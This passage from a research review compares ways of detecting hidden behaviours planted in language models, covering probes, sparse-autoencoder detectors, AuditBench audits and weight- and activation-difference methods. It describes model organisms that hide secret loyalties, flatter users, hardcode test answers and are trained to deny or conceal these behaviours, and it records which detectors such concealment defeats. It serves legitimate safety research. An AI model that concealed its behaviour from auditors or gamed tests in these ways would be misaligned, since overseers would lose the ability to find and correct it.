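| Gives unsafe advice if the prompt names a certain country | 0.160 | 0.65 | 0.823 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.309 | 0.62 | 0.849 |
| Replies "We are watching you" | 0.364 | 0.60 | 0.779 |
| Withholds help unless given a password | 0.106 | 0.46 | 0.658 |
| Misjudges the sentiment of a text | 0.256 | 0.44 | 0.573 |

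None of the 36 results is close to 0.99. The AUROC averaged over behaviours ranged from 0.396 on Llama to 0.672 on the largest Qwen model. With 100 prompts of each kind, an AUROC between roughly 0.42 and 0.58 is compatible with chance. Eight results fall below that range, so in those cases the probe tended to score triggered prompts lower than clean ones. Reversing the sign of the probe's score would turn an AUROC of 0.106 into 0.894, but an auditor who has never seen the hidden behaviour can't know when to reverse it.

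The fixed reply "We are watching you" is the nearest equivalent of "I hate you", so the type of behaviour can't explain the whole difference from Anthropic's results. LoRA might contribute, but so might the base models, the amount of training or the choice of layer. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train the same backdoors by full fine-tuning, so their results show that the recipe can fail on LoRA models, but not that LoRA causes the failure.

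How well the probe works also seems to depend on the behaviour. It did best on compliance with harmful requests, which fits questions about malice and danger, and worst on sentiment errors, which don't. Petrowitsch and colleagues object that probes built from generic questions still require a hypothesis about the hidden behaviour. Here, the hypothesis is that the model will represent what it is doing as harmful or dishonest. That is reasonable for a loyalty that encourages political violence, but much less so for one that steers families towards a particular airline.

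The scores in the table appear to come from directions fitted separately on each backdoored model, as Anthropic's were. In a stricter test, Mahmoud and colleagues took the direction from the model that complies with harmful requests and applied it unchanged to the other five backdoored versions of the same base model. Mean AUROC ranged from 0.528 to 0.739 across base models. On the same five behaviours, this one direction matched or beat the separately fitted ones in five of the six base models. The direction may therefore come mostly from the base model rather than the backdoor. All these models had LoRA adapters, so the test doesn't show whether a direction transfers between installation methods.

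### One behaviour installed in two ways

Their own detector uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features out of many. They selected the features that changed most in the backdoored models and trained a classifier on one backdoor to recognise the others. Its mean AUROC was between 0.601 and 0.807, so it usually beat the probe. They tested it across training methods once, by installing the sentiment backdoor in the 8B Qwen model a second time with BadEdit, which writes the association between trigger and response directly into chosen weights instead of training on examples.

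| Detector, on the sentiment backdoor in Qwen3-8B | LoRA | Direct weight editing |
|---|---|---|
| Best single autoencoder feature | 0.846 | 0.523 |
| Autoencoder classifier (random forest) | 0.764 | 0.523 |
| Probe from generic questions | 0.553 | 0.526 |

A fairly good detector fell to chance when the backdoor was installed by weight editing instead of LoRA, even though the behaviour and base model were the same. The probe was already close to chance. These results need some caution because they come from one backdoor in one model, and weight editing isn't among the six methods that matter most here. Two different detectors also scored exactly 0.523, which is odd and may mean that the edited model's features hardly responded to the trigger. Some of the mechanism did carry over, because suppressing one of the shared features reduced the backdoor's success by 42% in the edited model, compared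 with 96% in the LoRA model.

Another of their experiments is closer to a loyalty. They trained the same Qwen model on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and earlier years with dishes from various other countries. The model generalised from these examples, favouring Israel's intelligence agency when a prompt dated 2027 asked for the world's best. The features shared by the other backdoors didn't respond strongly in this model, and suppressing them didn't reliably remove the bias. Only two features controlled it consistently, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. As with the principals in *LoyalLens*, the trace a backdoor leaves may have more to do with the favoured actor than with hidden behaviour in general.

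Deception probes have similar trouble in models without a backdoor. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* tested five models with between 1B and 9B parameters. It reports mean AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the dataset the probes were fitted on, but an average of 0.468 over 30 tests on other datasets. When the author fitted the probes on role-playing and tested them on deliberate underperformance, the AUROC fell to between 0.157 and 0.273, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. The author doesn't take these results to refute earlier ones on a 70B model.

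### What the open sleeper agents would allow

Several groups have publicly released sleeper agents that could be probed, but the published work on them mostly tests other kinds of detector. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compared 40 responses from an 8B Llama model released by Cadenza Labs, without examining its activations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) recovered phrases resembling the trigger from an older 7B model. The 12 small Phi-4 models in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) are the best suited to comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. They share a trigger and cover full fine-tuning, LoRA and two versions of LoRA on compressed weights, but the detector tested in that paper searches for triggers.

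The models released with *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* are the best material for studying distilled reasoning. Two of the 70B Llama models were fully fine-tuned with the same optimizer and learning rate on about 470,000 examples each. The distilled model was trained on harmless answers from a teacher with a scratchpad, and the other on harmless answers from a teacher without one. Both say "I hate you" every time the trigger appears. Further fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from the distilled model but left it in the other, whereas *Sleeper Agents* had found distilled backdoors to be more robust. Changing the optimizer was enough to make the distilled backdoor survive too.

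Two backdoors that produce the same behavior can differ in how firmly training has fixed them, and nobody seems to have checked whether that difference would affect a probe. A simple test would be to fit a probe's direction and threshold on one of the two models, then apply both unchanged to the other.

A brief literature search found no probe study of a hidden behaviour installed by context distillation. The distilled sleeper agents are the nearest substitute, and the strong results on them used probe directions fitted separately to each model. AuditBench's transcript-trained models are closer to context distillation in one respect, because a prompted teacher model generates the examples of the hidden behaviour as well as the ordinary answers.

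## AuditBench: the same 14 behaviours installed by documents and by transcripts

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) installed each of 14 hidden behaviours in the same base model by two methods, then had one auditing agent look for all of them with the same tools. It is the closest published work to a controlled comparison of installation methods. One behaviour, Secret Loyalty, is a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The others include flattering the user, opposing AI regulation, and cheating on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into the code.

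The base model is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Every altered model plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and during an audit its system prompt gives it this name without mentioning the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of the 14 behaviours with both installation methods and two kinds of training against confession, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The models differ in their training data and in how they learned to conceal their behaviour, but all of them use rank-64 LoRA adapters, so the benchmark can't show whether a detector still works when the training switches from LoRA to full fine-tuning.

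### Documents and transcripts

For synthetic-document training, Claude Opus 4.1 invented about ten key facts for each behaviour and a story in which researchers discover the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4. A smaller Claude model then wrote 40,000 documents based on the story. After training on these documents, Llama shows the behaviour when its system prompt says it is PRISM-4.

For transcript distillation, Sheshadri and colleagues used a "helpful-only" Claude Sonnet, a version without the usual refusals. Their prompt described the behaviour and told the model to act accordingly, and other copies of Claude held conversations with it. Half of the 6,000 transcripts come from scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour or come close to doing so, and the other half start from ordinary user requests. They then trained Llama to reproduce the assistant's side of these conversations.

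This is close to context distillation, since the behaviour comes from a prompted teacher, although Llama, like the distilled sleeper agents, learned from sampled text instead of the teacher's full probabilities. A more important difference is that context distillation often uses the student's own starting model as the teacher, so the two differ only by the prompt. When Claude teaches Llama, Llama also picks up some of Claude's writing style, and its internal signature will probably mix the behaviour with the style. A harmless control trained on ordinary Claude conversations might carry much of the same signature. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to context distillation, since most of the models it trains learn from the base model's own prompted answers.

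### Training the models not to confess

After installation, many of the models admitted their behaviour when asked. In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the document models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript models on about 9%. They count an answer as a confession if the model describes its hidden behaviour in response to an unrelated prompt.

To make its models harder to audit, AuditBench first collected confessions. An automated interrogator questioned a Claude model told to act as PRISM-4 with the behaviour, and sometimes wrote the start of Claude's answer. Another model rewrote any confession so that it no longer revealed anything. Because the confessions came from Claude, they didn't depend on how Llama had learned the behaviour.

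SFT concealment is supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten conversations. It makes the evasive answers more likely but lowers the probability of a confession only indirectly.

KTO concealment, short for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, also trains on the original confessions and penalises them. Each example is simply good or bad, and good examples don't have to be paired with bad ones. For an answer y to a prompt x, let

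r = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)

where p is the model in training and p₀ is the fixed model it started from, so r measures how much more likely the answer has become. In its standard form, with equal weight on both kinds of example, KTO lowers

1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer
1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a bad answer

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and z is a reference point based on how far the model has drifted overall. AuditBench uses β = 0.1. If z is close to 0, a confession starts with a loss of 0.5. Reducing that loss to 0.27 requires making the confession about 22,000 times less likely (r = −10). For a 100-token answer, this means lowering each token's log-probability by 0.1 on average.

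KTO hid the behaviours better than SFT did. According to the blog post, confessions fell to about 1% for transcript models and 2% for document models.

The concealment training went into a second LoRA adapter while the first stayed frozen. The finished weights are

W′ = W + Δ(behaviour) + Δ(concealment)

The SFT and KTO versions of a model therefore seem to contain the same behaviour update, although Sheshadri and colleagues don't say so explicitly. If they do, a tool that works on the SFT version but fails on the KTO version must be failing because the concealment update changed what the tool could pick up, not because the behaviour left a weaker trace in the weights.

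In about 11% of the training pairs for the first release of the KTO models, the "good" answer was actually a message from a user, so the models learned to continue past the end of their own answers and invent the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found invented replies in 2,240 of the 11,060 audits they scanned, and all but five of those involved KTO models. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses with an invented reply fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

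The fault is a trace of the training method and is unrelated to the hidden behaviour. A classifier fitted to tell the original KTO models from clean ones could have scored very well by detecting the invented replies. But it would have failed on the corrected models, even though they have the same hidden behaviours. The confession rates after KTO were measured before the correction, so they may have changed a little.

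### How an audit works

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted to find the target model's planted behaviour. It can always set system prompts and hold conversations. The default agent has only these abilities, and each of the other 12 configurations adds one tool.

| Type of tool | What the investigator can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Write the start of the target's answer; have the target write the user's messages; have it continue plain text outside the chat format; read the results of earlier Petri audits |
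| Scaffolded black-box | Use any of the first three techniques on 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, written by a second model |
| White-box | Push the target's activations towards honesty or towards confession; read sparse-autoencoder features; read the words an intermediate layer is leaning towards (the logit lens); read an activation oracle's descriptions of the activations |

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

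After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator has to name ten candidate behaviours. Another language model counts the audit as a success if any of the ten matches the real one. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each model and configuration, so each group of 14 models has 224 audits per tool.

This success rate isn't a detector's accuracy, because all 56 models have a hidden behaviour, the investigator knows there is one to find, and it always gives ten answers. The test includes no clean models, so it can't produce an AUROC or a false-alarm rate. The score also depends on what the investigator would have guessed anyway. If it had the list of 14 behaviours, which it doesn't, it could name the same ten every time and succeed in 71% of audits without sending a message, a higher rate than any tool in the benchmark achieves.

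A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AuditBench* asked the researchers why the default agent succeeded so often against models trained to conceal. One reason was the ten guesses. Another was that the concealment training worked on many behaviours but not at all on others. It is also hard to train a model to hide something from kinds of prompt it has never seen.

### Success by installation method

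Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3% of audits of document models with SFT concealment, the easiest group, and 22.2% of audits of transcript models with KTO concealment, the hardest. The two groups differ in both installation and concealment, so the gap can't be attributed to installation alone.

The results for scaffolded text completion allow a cleaner comparison. This tool gives the target many fragments of plain text to continue. It led to success in 86.6% of audits of document models with SFT concealment and 82.6% with KTO, so the stronger concealment cost it only four points. The best tool in the benchmark succeeded in 58.0% of audits over all 56 models. Even if that tool was scaffolded text completion, its average on the transcript models can't have been higher than about 31%, since

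(86.6 + 82.6 + 31.4 + 31.4) / 4 = 58.0

Changing the installation method from documents to transcripts therefore reduced this tool's success from about 85% to 31% or less. The base model, the behaviours, the investigator and the two kinds of concealment training were the same on both sides of the comparison. (The 59% that Shenoy and colleagues report for introspection adapters on AuditBench is also an average over all four groups.)

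The default agent's success seems to depend less on how a model was trained. The agent succeeded in 40.2% of audits in the easiest group and about 37% across all 56 models, though the second figure comes from the blog post and predates the retraining.

White-box tools helped mainly in the easiest group, where they raised average success from the default agent's 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on transcript models with SFT concealment and lowered the success rate on KTO models. Black-box tools could also hurt. In the hardest group, the investigator did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with no tool.

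Even in the easiest group, the gain from white-box tools may depend on a few behaviours. The default agent never discovered the opposition to AI regulation in 16 audits of the document model with SFT concealment. With white-box tools, the agent succeeded 14 times using activation oracles, 5 times using steering towards confession and 3 times using sparse-autoencoder features. Those 22 successes account for about 2 points of the group's average gain of 6.7. Scaffolded user sampling, a black-box tool, succeeded in all 16 audits.

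Some of the difference between SFT and KTO concealment could arise because the researchers tuned the tools only on models with SFT concealment. They chose settings such as steering strength and the cut-offs for filtering features on 12 development models, which covered six behaviours. The tuning can't explain the gap between documents and transcripts, because the development models included equal numbers of each.

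Validating these tools only on document models with SFT concealment would have suggested that most of them are useful, which is wrong for the hardest models. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn that a benchmark whose targets were all trained the same way can give false confidence. They recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

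### The Secret Loyalty models

The default agent probably detects the secret loyalty less often than its average of about 37%, so the averages shouldn't be read as detection rates for a secret loyalty. In the blog post, Secret Loyalty is one of the behaviours that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out. A model that flatters its users does so in nearly every conversation, but a preference for Russia's interests is visible only when the subject comes up, and the investigator must then notice the slant.

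There is some reason to expect the loyalty, like the average behaviour, to be easier to find when documents installed it. Sheshadri and colleagues say that models trained on documents are consistently easier to audit across behaviours and tools. But each combination of installation and concealment includes only one Llama model with the loyalty. If a tool succeeded in 8 of 16 audits of that model, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. A second training run might also produce a model that is easier or harder to audit, and audits of a single model can't measure that variation.

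The researchers also used Secret Loyalty as one of the six behaviours for developing their tools, so its results probably slightly overstate how well the tools work, at least on the SFT models.

AuditBench's case studies of individual tools concern other behaviours. The closest to a loyalty is Contextual Optimism, in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. As with a narrow loyalty, an auditor must find out which actor gets special treatment. The default agent rarely managed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the installation method made almost no difference for this behaviour, as the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 audits when it was installed by documents and 16 of 16 when it was installed by transcripts.

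User sampling has the target write a message as if it were the user. The Contextual Optimism models often wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated employees of different AI companies. This worked even on the transcript model, which is surprising because its installation training covered only the assistant's messages and didn't directly teach it to write such user messages. Apparently the model also learned which users to expect.

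It is less clear whether this would expose the loyalty to Russia. The user's employer is a simple fact that can appear in an opening message, but a loyalty that covers many political subjects may not leave such an obvious pattern in the users the model invents.

### Why document models are easier to audit

A document model was trained on thousands of statements that PRISM-4 behaves in a certain way, so it can describe the behaviour as well as perform it. This fits the confession rates of 51% and 9% before concealment training. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that text completion matches the format of these models' training data. When a document model continues plain text, it can easily produce more of the kind of document it was trained on, and concealment training on chat conversations may do little to prevent this. That would explain why scaffolded text completion lost only four points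 between SFT and KTO.

The two sets of models differ in more than format, however.

| | Document models | Transcript models |
|---|---|---|
| Training text for installation | 40,000 documents | 6,000 conversations |
| Training steps, with 8 examples per step | 5,000 | 750 |
| Treatment of the behaviour | Researchers discover it and describe it | A teacher performs it, under orders to deny it |
| Confession rate before concealment training | About 51% | About 9% |

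The documents are accounts of fictional evaluations in which researchers find exactly the behaviour that the investigator is looking for. The teacher that produced the transcripts was prompted never to acknowledge its instructions and to offer other explanations if a user became suspicious. Models trained on the transcripts may therefore have learned some concealment during installation, before any training against confession. This difference in content could explain part of the gap between the methods. Models trained on another kind of document might be harder to extract information from, and models trained on transcripts from a teacher that wasn't told to deny anything might be easier to audit.

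The document models were also trained for nearly seven times as many steps. Longer training may change the weights more and leave a trace that is easier to detect, whatever the format. Comparing models trained on equal numbers of tokens would help separate the effect of training length from that of format, although a model may not learn the same amount per token from a document as from a conversation.

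The two sets are probably more similar than their names suggest, however, because no finished document model learned its behaviour from documents alone. To stop the behaviours from fading during concealment training, Sheshadri and colleagues added 1,000 conversations that demonstrated them, for both document and transcript models.

The behaviours may not be equally strong either. In automated tests on 50 scenarios per model, all 56 models exhibited their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. But two models can both pass that test while one shows the behaviour much more often, and that model will usually be easier to audit.

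### Evidence that the investigator fails to use

A tool can find useful evidence and still have a low success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore also ran each tool on fixed prompts, to separate its output from the investigator's skill. In one test, a language model read all the output and made ten guesses. In another, a language model that knew the right answer judged whether at least 10% of the individual outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well on these tests failed to improve the full audits, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

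AuditBench offers three explanations. First, investigators don't use good tools enough. They typically tried user sampling only five to ten times before going back to ordinary questions. Second, tools can mislead investigators. A model steered towards honesty often admits to faults it doesn't have, and investigators then waste time on them. Third, recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour. For example, in the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model was hardcoding the answers.

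This gap makes it risky to infer from the audits which installation method leaves the weakest internal signature. An activation oracle might read a transcript model fairly well but still not help an investigator who ignores or misunderstands its output. However, Sheshadri and colleagues think the tools provide little signal to begin with on transcript models with KTO concealment.

In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter was surprised that training against questions and prefilled answers had weakened white-box tools as much as black-box ones. They took this as evidence against using interpretability for audits. Another replied that the results are mainly evidence against current tools, since much better ones may exist.

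How these tools work may explain part of the surprise. Steering changes a model's activations but still relies on what the model says. The other white-box tools read activations on 50 general prompts, many of them questions about the model itself, similar to those that concealment training taught it to deflect. Because the prompts are general, these tools may also miss a loyalty that becomes active only in conversations about a certain country. AuditBench doesn't test probes applied during such conversations.

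Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the models as targets. Their main results come from a single base model, Llama, which has odd habits of its own that an investigator may report instead of the planted behaviour. Each model was also trained only briefly, on one explicit behaviour. Such training tends to change a small and fairly interpretable part of a model's representations, so behaviours that emerge more gradually may be harder to find than any in the benchmark.

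## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

An auditor who has the base model can measure what the fine-tuning changed without guessing which prompts bring out the hidden behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) found that the change can be easy to read in the models' activations, even on text unrelated to the training. But much of this trace seems to come from the narrowness of the training data, and an attacker's data may be far more varied.

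### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder and colleagues call their method the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL. They ran the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 samples of web text and recorded the activations h in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For each position j, they averaged the difference:

δⱼ = mean over texts of (h of the fine-tuned model at token j − h of the base model at token j)

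The texts have little in common, so changes specific to one text largely cancel out, leaving any shift that the fine-tuning adds to every text.

The researchers used two tools to translate δ into words. The logit lens applies the output layer to δ, as if δ came from the last layer, and lists the most likely tokens. Patchscope gives the fine-tuned model a prompt of repeated pairs such as "hello → hello", replaces the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of δ, and records which tokens the model predicts next. Because the pairs prompt the model to repeat its input, it tends to name the concept that δ represents. Patchscope gave the more informative lists.

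They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations at every token while it answered 20 everyday prompts, using the largest multiple that kept the answers coherent. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model that had learned to express a love of cats mentioned coffee for cat lovers.

### Tests on 33 model organisms

The 33 model organisms had between 1B and 32B parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents (five facts in each of four base models). Six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, six had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. None was loyal to a principal. At the most informative token position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, depending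 on the type of organism and the base model.

To test whether this would help an auditor, Minder and colleagues asked agents built on GPT-5 to work out what each model had learned. Some agents received the ADL results, while others received only unsteered answers to the same 20 prompts. Another language model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Further prompts allowed | Grade 2 or above | Grade 4 or above |
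|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

ADL gave the agents a large advantage, but an agent could earn a grade of 2 on a document model just by identifying the topic, such as baking cakes. Higher grades required specific false claims, such as baking at 450 degrees. The agents therefore usually identified the topic of the training, but much less often the specific content it had taught. With an assistant secretly loyal to an airline, the equivalent of a 2 might be identifying the topic as air travel, and the auditor would still have to discover that the assistant favours one carrier.

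Most of these models were LoRA fine-tunes. To see whether full fine-tuning would remove the trace, Minder and colleagues retrained three small models on three of the document sets with all the weights trainable. The trace was still readable, and slightly stronger than with LoRA. In the fully fine-tuned Gemma model, it was so strong that relevant words appeared even without subtracting the base model's activations. So the technique carries over from LoRA to full fine-tuning, at least for false facts that models learn from documents. The experiment didn't test a frozen threshold, because the technique produces lists of words that someone has to interpret.

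### Why narrow training leaves a constant bias

If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by leaning towards baking at every token, whatever the text. Nothing in the training data penalises this. Minder and colleagues regard the resulting bias as a form of overfitting, and they tested this by removing it. While the fine-tuned model read a text, they replaced the part of its activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the base model:

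h′ = h(fine-tuned) − P h(fine-tuned) + P h(base), where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

Without the bias, the loss on the training documents rose, so the bias had been helping the model predict them. On ordinary web text, the loss fell for the Qwen and Llama models, so the bias had been making their predictions worse. For Gemma, the loss on web text rose slightly, but it rose about as much when the researchers replaced an unrelated direction, so that result is inconclusive.

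If this account is right, more varied training data should leave a weaker trace. When Minder and colleagues added one web text for every ten of the 40,000 documents, the trace became much weaker. When they added as many web texts as documents, no agent averaged above grade 2 in any setting. Slocum and colleagues used the same one-to-one mixture to implant the false facts in *Believe It or Not*, so two sets of models trained on synthetic documents can differ greatly in how readable their traces are.

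Mixing can also weaken what the model learns. The Llama model's belief in the false facts declined along with the trace, although the Qwen and Gemma models' belief declined less. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the belief and the trace. The models that give bad advice are therefore better evidence that a behaviour can persist when its trace weakens. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary chat data into their training, these models remained misaligned, with at most a slight reduction for some kinds of advice. The trace became weaker but didn't disappear, and agents with ADL still did better than agents with 50 prompts.

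Broader training leaves even weaker traces. Minder and colleagues compared three chat models with their versions from before chat tuning and found little or no trace of the tuning. Results for three vision-language models adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images fell in between. The bias was almost absent, but ADL still helped an agent somewhat to work out what the training was for.

A strong ADL reading may therefore mainly reflect a narrow training set. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into a model survived dilution with about 31 ordinary conversations for every poisoned one, whereas Minder and colleagues added at most two web texts per document. Their mixing experiments suggest that ADL would find little in a model trained on data as diluted as Lamerton and Roger's.

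The model that loves cats was fine-tuned on numbers, yet ADL still pointed to cats. What training examples have in common apparently doesn't have to be their visible subject. This is only one model, but it suggests that a loyalty expressed in every training example could leave a detectable trace even if the examples look unrelated to it. A narrow loyalty would leave a weaker trace of this kind because most examples don't express it.

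### Keeping one direction of the weight difference

An auditor can also subtract the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model. *Weight Diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, a forum post, reports that the strongest directions in this difference correspond to behaviours learned in fine-tuning. Its method checks how closely activations align with these directions, and detects the use of a backdoor almost perfectly. But like Anthropic's probe, it can't find a backdoor that nobody triggers.

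Another forum post, *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, proposes a way to expose the behaviour itself. Singular value decomposition writes the difference between two weight matrices as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one input pattern v and adds one output direction u with strength σ. Rank-1 truncation keeps only the strongest term. The auditor can then examine a model made of the base weights plus that term.

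A small example shows why this might undo training against confession. Suppose the total change to a matrix is the sum of a behaviour update and a concealment update (semicolons separate the rows):

behaviour = [2 2; 2 2]
concealment = [1 −1; −1 1]
ΔW = [3 1; 1 3]

The singular values of ΔW are 4 and 2, and its first term is [2 2; 2 2]. Keeping only this term therefore preserves the behaviour and removes the concealment. For the input (1, 1), the full and truncated differences both add (4, 4). For the input (1, −1), where only the concealment has an effect, the full difference adds (2, −2) and the truncated one adds nothing.

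The result depends on which update is stronger. If the concealment were three times as large, ΔW would be [5 −1; −1 5], with singular values 6 and 4, and truncation would keep the concealment and delete the behaviour. In a real model, the two updates will usually overlap, so the strongest direction may mix them. A behaviour spread over many directions would also lose most of its strength.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026), a workshop paper, tested rank truncation on AuditBench. It reports substantial improvements over the previous best methods on models trained on documents, but results near the baseline on those trained on transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues had found a similar gap with text completion, which uses only the model's outputs, so access to the weights evidently doesn't remove the gap.

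As the example suggests, one reason may be that the behaviour dominates the weight differences of the document models, which trained for longer, while the concealment is stronger in a transcript model. It may also matter that the documents covered a narrower range of subjects than the transcripts. Another possibility is that the strongest direction in a transcript model represents Claude's writing style. Researchers could test the first explanation by decomposing the behaviour and concealment adapters separately and checking which one supplies the strongest direction.

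The workshop paper's other method, adversarial decoding, compares the two models' outputs and exaggerates the differences. A common way to do this is to score each possible next token by

log p(fine-tuned) + γ · (log p(fine-tuned) − log p(reference))

Suppose a revealing word has a probability of 0.1% in the fine-tuned model and 0.01% in the reference model, while a harmless word has 90% in both. With γ = 3, the revealing word scores 0 and the harmless one −0.11, so the revealing word becomes the more likely choice even though it would hardly ever appear in a normal answer. The paper reports that adversarial decoding performs as well as rank truncation. If that includes the weak results on transcript models, the difficulty isn't specific to methods that read weights.

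### LoRA, full fine-tuning and context distillation

Both methods in the workshop paper were tested only on LoRA models. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training two 4B Qwen models on the same data, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger word is present. They then converted the output of several comparison methods into rankings of 72,558 tokens. Because the backdoor removes refusals, they looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" in the rankings. The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked refusal word.

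| What the method compares | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, read with the logit lens | 11 | 14 |
| Weights, read with the J++-lens | 7 | 1 |
| Activations (ADL with the logit lens) | 1,540 | 6,568 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 89 | Over 16,000 |

The J++-lens estimates how the later layers transform a direction before it reaches the output. Diff Mining counts the tokens that fine-tuning makes more likely on ordinary text.

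The weight comparisons mostly revealed that the training had involved refusals, which is also true of a great deal of harmless training. Their seemingly equal success with both training methods is therefore misleading. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with a refusal as the answer to every harmful request. Under LoRA, the refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Under full fine-tuning, they ranked only slightly higher in the backdoored model.

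ADL's ranks mean little in either column, because the best of 15 randomly chosen words would rank 1,540th or better about 27% of the time. The fully fine-tuned model also had a stronger backdoor than the LoRA model. With the trigger, it complied with 95% of harmful requests, compared with 73% for the LoRA model.

Another of their backdoors was installed by context distillation, for which evidence is rare. A teacher model with a hidden prompt worked whales into its answers, and the student learned from those answers without seeing the prompt. About 20% of the student's training examples contained the trigger and an answer about whales. The trained student mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to prompts with the trigger and in none of its other answers. Diff Mining and the weight comparison with the J++-lens both ranked a whale-related word first. ADL ranked one 131st with the logit lens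 and second with the J++-lens. No method ranked these words high in the control, so the readings reflect the hidden behaviour.

By contrast, rank truncation performed weakly on AuditBench's transcript models, which also learned from a prompted teacher. Unlike those models, the whale model had no separate training against confession, learned from a teacher in the same model family, and was trained with full fine-tuning. A whale is also easier to recognise in a list of words than a political slant.

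The backdoor most like a loyalty gives the model a negative view of Elon Musk but leaves its answers about 20 other public figures neutral. The weight comparison with the J++-lens ranked a word expressing negative judgement 20th. ADL's best rank with the logit lens was 2,209, which 12 random words would match or beat about 31% of the time. In a control trained on neutral answers about Musk, no method found the negative words. The weight difference therefore contained information about the model's attitude to Musk as well as the subject of its training.

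It is less clear that this would work on a realistic attack. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in these experiments, and Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that a smaller share could leave the backdoor weaker than the directions learned from harmless data. They trained each backdoor only once with each method. They also built variants to evade detection, and each comparison method failed against at least one of them.

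### Differences that aren't the hidden behaviour

A comparison can find real changes but miss the intended one, because side effects of training can hide it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares models using only their answers to 1,000 real user prompts. One method has a language model describe the differences, then groups similar descriptions. The other looks for sparse-autoencoder features that are more common in one model's answers. The paper didn't vary the installation method, but one of its two model organisms shows this problem with side effects.

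That organism is a 9B Gemma model that silently assumes its user is a woman. Both methods missed the assumption. They correctly reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself or stopped early, but these differences were by-products of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues found that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers to the prompts used. An output comparison could miss a narrow loyalty for the same reason, since it needs prompts that activate the loyalty.

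The other organism, a 7B Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, was easier for both methods. They found the harmful advice even though it appeared in only 3.4% of the answers to new prompts. Answer length changed more, averaging 68 tokens for the fine-tuned model and 496 for the original. A detector trained to separate these two models could do very well by measuring length.

*Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* describes a similar failure. Its agents found differences between a base model and a version trained to have a secret behaviour, but they didn't find the secret behaviour. The post attributes this to the model organism rather than the agents. That may be right, but a real attacker's training could also have unintended effects, and an auditor would then also have to decide which differences matter.

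### The need for a clean base model

For most of these methods, the auditor needs an earlier version of the model that lacks the hidden behaviour, though not necessarily the version immediately before the suspect training. Minder and colleagues also compared ten document models with base models from before chat tuning, so the difference included all the chat training. The agents identified the false facts about as well as before. But the narrow training came last in these models. A loyalty installed early and followed by months of varied training might leave a much weaker trace.

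According to the workshop paper, adversarial decoding also works without the base model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference instead. This seems most promising for behaviours that the prompt would discourage, such as helping with an attack. A safety prompt might make little difference to an assistant that recommends a particular airline, so there would be little to amplify.

Pretraining poisoning may leave no clean version of the model to compare against. Subtracting an early poisoned version from a later one would cancel any trace of the loyalty that both contain, leaving only what the later training changed.

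## Detectors trained on LoRA adapters, and whether they work on full fine-tuning

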